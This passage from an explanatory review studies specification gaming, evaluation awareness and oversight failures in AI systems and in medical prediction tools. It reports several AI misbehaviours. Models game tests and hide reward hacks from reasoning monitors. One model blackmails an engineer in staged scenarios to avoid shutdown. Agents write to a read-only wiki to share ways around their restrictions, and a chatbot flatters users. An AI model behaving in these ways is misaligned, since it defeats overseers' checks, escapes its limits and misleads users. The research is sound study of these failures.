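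Teammates' behaviour also affects whether agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 33% of them cheated in the first round. The share was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% among those that had seen one rejected by an AI reviewer.

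Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. Most benchmarks test one agent at a time, so the cheating rates they measure could be much too low for agents that work in teams.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. Test environments often contain clues, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) mentions inconsistent data and unrealistic tool responses.

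Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched the models' visible reasoning for suspicions that they were being tested. They found a few, including one from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the email setting, but the rate was extremely low. The true rate may be higher, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and most companies release only summaries of the reasoning or none of it.

A model that suspects it is being tested may cheat less because it expects the examiners to disapprove, or more because it takes the test for a puzzle and sees no harm in getting round it. According to MIRI, Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, which allowed it to find the answers online and decode them.

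### Better aligned, or better at spotting the grader

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely cheat on Gray Swan's test. Perhaps their developers have trained them to respect what users want. The models may instead have become better at recognising what is being graded, and a reward-seeking model that expected a penalty for cheating would get the same low cheating score as an honest one.

OpenAI favours the first explanation for GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model that leads Gray Swan's table. It describes changes at several stages of training, from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and calls Astra better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is better evidence of alignment than a low score on a benchmark, because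 tasks taken from real work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the model falsified data much less often than Sol but remarked far more often in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Better training could have made the model more honest while greater capability made it better at recognising tests. The model could also have falsified data less often because it recognised that it was being tested. The two rates alone can't show which explanation is correct.

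Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour by interfering with that awareness. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more in some staged scenarios, so its awareness had been lowering at least some of its measured rates of misconduct. The scenarios covered misconduct in general, and the result doesn't show how large the effect is for cheating on ordinary tasks or for newer models.

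Awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain all of Gray Swan's ranking. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash faced the same scenarios as GPT-6.2 Astra and cheated in more than half of their runs. If awareness alone explained the difference, these two recent models would have had to miss the test almost every time, or notice it and cheat anyway. Differences in training are a simpler explanation, and they fit AISI's finding that cheating doesn't track capability. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real. It is much less certain how much would remain when a model believes its work is genuine, so the 0.8% is not a reliable forecast for such work.

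To check whether a model cheats less when it recognises a test, researchers could give it two versions of each task that have the same loophole and differ only in how realistic they look. If the model cheated more often in the realistic version, the less realistic one would have understated how often it cheats. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because a sufficiently perceptive model might recognise both versions as tests.

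## Incidents in training runs and deployed systems

Incidents involve real patients, users or training runs, so they avoid the problem that a model may recognise a staged test. They also show failures that nobody set out to produce. However, they rarely have a control group. An investigator usually has one system, one bad outcome and several possible causes, and often has to rely on the account of the company responsible.

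### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to decide who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied a widely used example at a large teaching hospital. The software used patients' past insurance claims to predict the cost of their future care. Patients in the top 3% of predicted costs qualified automatically, and the hospital referred others in the top 45% to their doctors, who decided whether to put them forward.

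The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need. Cost was a reasonable proxy, since sick people generally cost more and insurers already have the figures. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers to getting care and to differences in how doctors and Black patients interact, including lower trust. An accurate forecast of spending will therefore understate Black patients' needs, even if the program, like this one, doesn't use race as an input.

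The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

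That simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a program making forecasts would not know. In a more practical test, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of a model's top 3% when it predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of the proxy, because the researchers kept the rest of the method the same.

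Obermeyer and colleagues also contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the White patients. A new score that combined predictions of cost and health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study doesn't measure how many people became sicker because they didn't get a place.

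This case is a specification failure. The program did what its literal objective required and predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so nothing suggests brittle generalisation. It is a less dramatic kind of specification gaming than the boat's behaviour in CoastRunners, because the gap between cost and need was already present in ordinary patients' records and the program did not find a strange loophole.

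Oversight failed too. Anyone who compared the program's predicted costs with real ones would have found it accurate. Doctors could correct the selection when they decided whom to enrol, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' decisions made up for only a small part of the disparity. The researchers could see the problem because they had both the scores and the patients' medical records.

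### A sepsis alarm in another hospital

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its organs, and it can kill quickly if untreated. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, developed a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the figure at Michigan was 63%.

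At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, but these were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals do before using the model. Tuning the threshold could have traded missed cases for false alarms, but it could not have improved the 63% figure, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

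Epic's definition of sepsis in training relied partly on billing codes, which hospitals record to get paid, while the Michigan study used clinical criteria. Some of the drop may therefore come from a poor proxy for sepsis, and some from the change in patients and working practices at the new hospital.

Later work at Michigan found another problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions:

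| Predictions included | Patient with sepsis ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so the model did little better than chance when its warning would have been most useful. Its inputs included treatment decisions such as orders for antibiotics, which are a good sign of sepsis in old records but appear only once a doctor already suspects an infection. The model had learned from a cue that was usually missing when doctors needed the warning, much as the CoinRun agent had learned from a coin that was always in the same place.

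The pandemic provides a simpler example of brittle generalisation. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) reports that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% around the time the first COVID-19 patients arrived, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of those alerts may have been useful, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020 because so many were spurious.

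At Michigan, the model and its objective stayed the same while the patients changed. The system became less competent, and staff noticed and stopped using it. This is the clearest example here of one type of failure occurring alone, because oversight worked.

The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had changed the model's definition of sepsis, reduced its reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training deals with differences between hospitals, but it can't prepare the model for a disease that none of the hospital's patients have had.

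### User approval and GPT-4o

Unlike the two medical systems, which made predictions about patients, a chatbot influences the people who judge it. The best-documented case of this going wrong in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

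OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. These signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

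Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

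Changes that seem safe separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the old reward scores a frank reply 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. Any one change leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.12, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem. With all three changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.04, and training begins to favour it.

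OpenAI made several kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reports about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers to high-stakes questions | No specific result |
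| User trial | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec explicitly discourages the behaviour. The expert testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

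The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same measure as the reward. If thumbs ratings favour flattery during training, they will also favour it in a trial, however many users take part. This is a real example of the fourth premise in the argument for a shared structure, that the evaluator shares the proxy's blind spots.

OpenAI then released the update, which had good test results, even though a few experienced testers had doubts. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how strong a warning their doubts were.

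The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the new version after widespread complaints that the model praised users uncritically and even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

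Nobody has published a good estimate of the harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but that figure is not the number who used this version or received bad advice from it. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, emotional reliance and risky decisions, but its accounts do not document particular injuries.

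The two accounts also differ in their explanations. In the first, which VentureBeat dates to 29 April, OpenAI says it put too much weight on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, from 2 May, it identifies the new reward signal and says that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. The explanations are compatible, but neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal. User approval is a plausible cause, and the experiments by Williams and colleagues support it, but OpenAI has not shown how much of the sycophancy came from this signal.

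The case still fits the definition of specification gaming well, since OpenAI did not want the behaviour and it appears to have scored well with users. It is also a clear failure of oversight, because the release process had no test for the problem and managers gave the ratings more weight than the testers' doubts.

The evidence for brittle generalisation is weaker. Users in the trial apparently approved of the same behaviour that caused complaints after release, so the model's behaviour need not have changed when it reached a wider public. However, OpenAI says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This shift made flattery more dangerous and the existing tests less adequate, even if it did not cause the flattery.

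OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let more users try updates early, and to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users soon regret, but satisfaction is still a proxy, because someone can be happy for years with advice that does them no good.

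### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not normally penalise a model's written reasoning.

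Penalising a model for writing that it plans to cheat can train it to cheat without saying so. Suppose a model attempts a programming task twice and hard-codes the answers that the tests expect both times. In the first attempt it writes that it will do this, and in the second it doesn't. If the penalty falls only on the first attempt, training makes the second more likely, even if the model has no plan to hide anything.

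Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

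The 61% fall was in suspicious wording, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the total, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half when it had increased.

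In a comparable run after Google hid the model's reasoning, the frequency of hacking terms stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning changed its wording. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether hacking itself increased in that second run. The penalty may therefore not have caused the 26% rise, since training on tasks with loopholes can increase hacking without any such penalty.

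Some models may be especially prone to this kind of silence. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. This ability makes reasoning with no sign of misbehaviour weaker evidence that a model behaved well, though it doesn't show that the model will conceal anything.

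In Google's case, the model gamed its specification and also weakened oversight, because the words it left out were evidence that people would have used to notice the failure. Experiments that deliberately penalise written reasoning test the same mechanism with better controls. Google reports no harm to users from its small run. The incident is useful mainly because the company examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning.

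### Why the public record is incomplete

Google could have kept its accidental penalty private, since it affected no released model. Companies usually decide whether, when and in how much detail to tell the public about such events. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its models had gone beyond the bounds of a security evaluation.

Outsiders sometimes find an incident first. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describes how researchers found 18,000 posts by AI agents on an obscure German wiki. The agents identified themselves as coming from OpenAI. Their task apparently involved looking things up on the web, and they were supposed to be able to read pages but not write to them. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to ask one another for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

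This was specification gaming through a gap in the environment. The posts dated from mid-June 2026, and the researchers say that activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out. OpenAI's internal oversight may therefore have worked, though late. The company later acknowledged the incident and said it was developing a framework for deciding when and how to share such cases. Outsiders could discover the messages because the agents left them on a public site, whereas a similar failure inside a company's own network would leave no public trail.

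Even a frank report usually reconstructs the cause afterwards. Because investigators already know the outcome, they can mistake a tester's vague unease for a clear warning, or the most recent change for the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training models with different targets. Few companies publish a comparable test after an incident.

Near misses are the largest gap in the record. When a routine check catches a bad model before release, the developers correct it and usually have no reason to tell anyone. This makes it harder to tell from incidents whether the three failures are connected. Suppose 100 of a company's updates have a flawed reward, and its checks catch 80 of them. The 20 that reach the public all involve both a specification failure and an oversight failure, even if the checks are no worse at catching flawed rewards than other faults.

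The health-cost program and GPT-4o both reached the public through a filter of this kind, so it isn't surprising that their rewards and their checks failed together. To find out whether flawed rewards make oversight failures more likely, researchers would need to know about the 80 updates the company stopped and how well the same checks caught other kinds of faults.

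## Experiments with remedies

Incident reports do not show whether the three failures are connected. Trials of remedies are more informative because researchers can treat one failure and measure the effect on the others. If the failures share a structure, a remedy for one should reduce the others or shift the problem elsewhere, rather than leave them unchanged.

This test is lenient because two of the three possible outcomes would support the argument. A remedy might also reduce many kinds of failure for an uninteresting reason, such as making the model more cautious about everything. The most useful trials are those in which a remedy aimed at one kind of failure changes another kind, and a comparison run shows that the remedy caused the change.

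### Penalising the plan to cheat

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) describes the best-known case of displacement. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks with tests that it could cheat, while a weaker model monitored its written reasoning. This monitor caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. They then used the monitor's verdict to reduce the model's reward when it wrote that it meant to cheat. Under light training this worked, and the model became both more honest and more capable. Under heavier training it still cheated at a significant rate, but it had learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning.

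Penalising the cheating that a monitor flags can make unannounced cheating the most rewarding strategy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that cheating always passes the tests and earns 1 point, that an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and that any flagged attempt earns nothing. If the monitor flags 95% of openly planned cheats but only 20% of unannounced ones, open cheating earns 0.05 points on average, honest work earns 0.3 and unannounced cheating earns 0.8. The penalty makes open cheating less rewarding than honest work, but the tests still reward cheating as much as before. Wang and colleagues consider ad hoc patches insufficient for much the same reason.

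This result supports the common-structure argument more than the earlier examples of displacement do, because here a remedy for specification gaming weakened oversight. In the earlier examples, models replaced one exploit with another after Williams and colleagues filtered a chatbot's training data and after Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning also weakened oversight, roughly tripling the share of hacks that the model did not mention. The monitor was a good check until it became part of the reward, which made it another proxy.

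Developers can keep the monitor out of the reward, but they must then tolerate some visible cheating while they repair the tests. Even if nobody penalises written reasoning, it may become a weaker check as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

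### Training on cases like the test

Other remedies have had only local effects. In 2025, Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and attributes it mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model acted on its own and used tools.

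On this account, the blackmail came from brittle generalisation, since no reward had encouraged it. The evidence is that the blackmail rate fell slightly during further training, whereas a faulty reward should have raised it. But that training concentrated on alignment, so it is a weak test of whether the rewards for other tasks encouraged blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it took a harmful action in three staged scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

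| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning added | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the model refusing to do almost exactly what the test tempted it to do reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test by only a third. Adding explicit reasoning about values reduced it far more. Training on similar dilemmas eventually succeeded on the test itself, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very unlike those dilemmas it misbehaved much more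 often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The local success also made oversight harder, because the training removed one symptom of a wider problem, the high blackmail rate, without removing much of the problem itself. Anthropic reports a perfect score on the blackmail test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. That score alone does not show which of those models had been trained on cases similar to the test.

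If a remedy fixes one failure and leaves the others unchanged, the result seems to count against a shared structure. It is fairer to accept that failures with a similar structure can have separate immediate causes inside a network. A defender could reply that the test score was a proxy, that training optimised it, and that the improvement generalised badly, so the result is another example of the same pattern. But wider, local and displaced effects would then all count as support, and no trial of a remedy could count against the argument.

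Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it comes from the Anthropic team that studies the internals of the company's models, and it is seven months newer than the work by Kutasov and colleagues.

Direct training on benchmarks has worked better in another study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, by repeatedly trying to raise scores on public safety benchmarks. Their strongest methods also improved results on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These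 methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, each agent worked on one failure at a time. The improvement on new tests is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the failures share a cause than a remedy for sycophancy that also reduced deception would be.

### Teaching reasons and traits

The last row of the table shows a remedy with a wider effect. In these examples, the user faces a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting round oversight, and Claude gives them considered advice. Claude takes no action and uses no tools, so the training looks much less like the test. Training on these examples still worked as well as training on the larger set of similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did better in the broader audit.

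Training on ethical advice was not enough by itself. Claude drafted an answer to each user and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, only slightly below the 22% with no extra training. The benefit seems to come from well-explained reasons, which had also lowered the rate from 15% to about 3% in the training on similar dilemmas.

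In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model without relevant safety training treats the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and continues it with the sort of AI found in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

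The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also aimed at harmless behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo the effect. Jose and Stastny cite less encouraging research at OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues, who found that gains from training on alignment documents often did not last through further post-training or carry over to more realistic tests.

These experiments all concern brittle generalisation. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

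At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found an effect on reward hacking in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They supplemented an otherwise ordinary post-training run with a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The examples were realistic conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering, in which pressure or competing incentives made good behaviour harder. They trained a comparison model from the same starting point with the same amount of computing.

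The model with the trait training did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of reward hacking, deception and harmful advice. When the trait examples came only from health conversations, it still improved on tests outside health, including tests of reward hacking. It also improved on health evaluations when trained without any examples from health or science.

If the training had made no difference, about half of the 53 benchmarks (26 or 27) should have improved. Forty-four did, which is well above that, although many of the benchmarks measure overlapping things and so aren't independent trials. The count also doesn't show how large the improvements were. One of the public reward hacking tests comes from earlier work that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call "toyish and unrealistic".

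The same model was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, while prompts asking for helpful answers worked as well as before. Its behaviour also worsened less when the researchers trained it on bad medical advice. But the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't yet tell how much of the protection came from the traits.

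A common cause could explain why rewarding honesty in health conversations reduced cheating elsewhere. But nobody in this study repaired a proxy or improved the evaluator that had allowed the cheating. That cause might be something like the model's general character, which the four premises don't cover. The study is therefore better evidence that the failures are linked inside language models than that the premises explain the link.

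### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions to match a flawed training signal instead of correcting the signal. If the tests reward programs that work only on the listed inputs, developers ask for such a program in the training prompt. They then remove this request when they deploy the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions that all hard-coded the expected answer. The model learned to cheat when trained in the normal way. When the training prompts included a request to cheat, it cheated less on normal prompts afterwards and wrote more correct programs. Two of the four wordings of the request left it better at the task than before training. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to write in another programming language,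 worked much less well.

The method also helped with a case of brittle generalisation. A Llama model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, from data in which reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambience had the lower scores. Ordinary training made the model rely on ambience, much as the CoinRun agent relied on the right-hand end of the level. When the training prompt told the model to give such reviews a higher score, the model recovered most of the lost accuracy.

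The same technique therefore worked for bad examples and for good examples with a misleading pattern. This is the most direct support from these trials for the idea that specification gaming and brittle generalisation have something in common. The support is limited because the technique was applied separately to each failure, and no single intervention fixed both. The models were also small and learned by imitating examples instead of by trial and error.

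Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose an explanation: the request makes the bad examples less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose a model produces some behaviour with probability $p$, which depends on a single adjustable number $z$ through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training it to imitate one example of that behaviour pushes $z$ upwards with a strength of

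$$\frac{d \ln p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

The push is 0.98 if $p$ is 0.02 under a normal prompt, but only 0.1 if an explicit request has already raised $p$ to 0.9.

Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a model to write in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that the better a prompt brought out a behaviour before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning that behaviour, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five tests. The fifth test allowed no comparison because no prompt had brought out any cheating beforehand.

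Inoculation can also work in reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny told Llama-3.3-70B during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation, perhaps because misalignment had spread less in the models they tested, leaving less to prevent.

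An obvious objection is that Llama still learned to pass the tests without solving the problems, and that a model that spends its training cheating gets little practice at programming. Whether the model later cheats for users seems to depend on what the prompt described. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models cheated almost every time while the prompt included a hint about the loophole, and hardly ever once the researchers removed the hint. Tan and colleagues used a much broader prompt, which called the model a malicious, evil assistant. This largely prevented wider misalignment, but the models kept the narrow habits in their training data, such as writing insecure code.

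Some of the wider misalignment may also remain but appear only with certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out broadly misaligned answers, although they had never used that prompt in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so an evaluator who never used the trigger would conclude that the remedy had worked.

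Inoculation is also sensitive to wording. In a sycophancy experiment by Wichers and colleagues, one prompt told the model to behave as though the user's answer were right. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective. Developers also have to know what the shortcut is. A prompt that named the wrong feature of the restaurant reviews did much worse. Similarly, moving the coin in training helps only if someone suspects that its position matters. Instructions at the time of use, which reduce specification gaming without eliminating it, can have the same drawback.

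Inoculating a model in advance has had worse results. Jose and Stastny tried this with documents that presented reward hacking as useful, but the documents raised misalignment on all ten components of their measure. One of the usual inoculation prompts also became unreliable on the resulting model.

### Correcting mistakes as they appear

Developers can keep checking and retraining a model after release instead of relying on it to generalise well. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano set out when this would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect feedback and retrain it.

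Under those conditions, distribution shift causes only temporary trouble. The system makes mistakes in the new situation, the evaluator gives them low scores, and retraining corrects them. If a system makes $T$ decisions and meets $k$ shifts, with at most $n$ bad decisions before each correction and a cost of at most $c$ for each one, then

$$\text{average loss} \le \frac{k\,n\,c}{T}$$

Suppose the warehouse robot moves to the second building, and the company takes a 40-hour week to notice the parcels at the fire exit and retrain it. At 60 parcels an hour, the robot misplaces 2,400. If each parcel costs 50 pence to move, the total is £1,200. The misplaced parcels are 2% of the 120,000 the robot handles in a year.

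The quality of the feedback still matters. Continued training brings the robot back to the belt if the feedback comes from a belt sensor, but makes it better at waving if the feedback comes from the old scan counter. In a low-stakes setting, goal misgeneralisation therefore does only temporary harm, and specification gaming and poor oversight become the single problem of giving the right feedback. Christiano uses the argument to separate research problems and does not claim that all real uses of AI are low-stakes. Updating a proxy as the world changes similarly works only if the system does damage more slowly than the designer reacts.

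Irreversible acts break the condition. Parcels in front of a fire exit cost 50 pence each on an ordinary day, but if there is a fire that week, no retraining will help the people inside. The tree-cutting agent that Shah and colleagues built kept learning, but this didn't help once it had cut down the last tree, because trees could not grow back. An act that ends the feedback is also irreversible, so the argument also requires that a system can't quickly corrupt its own training or take control away from people. A reward-seeking model might behave well while it expects someone to grade it, then misbehave at the first chance to stop the grading.

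Rare cases are a problem when they are expensive. If the robot mishandles one kind of parcel, which turns up once in every 10,000, and the company reviews 1% of its work, a reviewer will on average first see the mistake at its hundredth occurrence, after a million parcels and more than eight years. If each mistake costs 50 pence, the damage by then is £50, which is negligible. If the parcels contain batteries that catch fire and each mistake costs £50,000, the damage is £5 million. The company can't tell from the robot's average performance so far which situation it is in.

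The argument also fails when the evaluator mistakes the robot's bad work for good, because retraining then reinforces the mistake. OpenAI received a steady supply of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from GPT-4o users, but those ratings probably helped to cause the model's sycophancy, and the correction had to come from another source. The correction came within days, soon enough for most users but not necessarily for someone who had already acted on reckless advice.

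The quality of feedback also changes during training. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the monitor was reliable at first, but heavy training against its verdicts made it less so. Collecting those verdicts more often would not have helped. The developers needed a check that never entered the reward. The warehouse company would have such a check if it occasionally sent someone to inspect the floor and kept their findings out of the robot's score.
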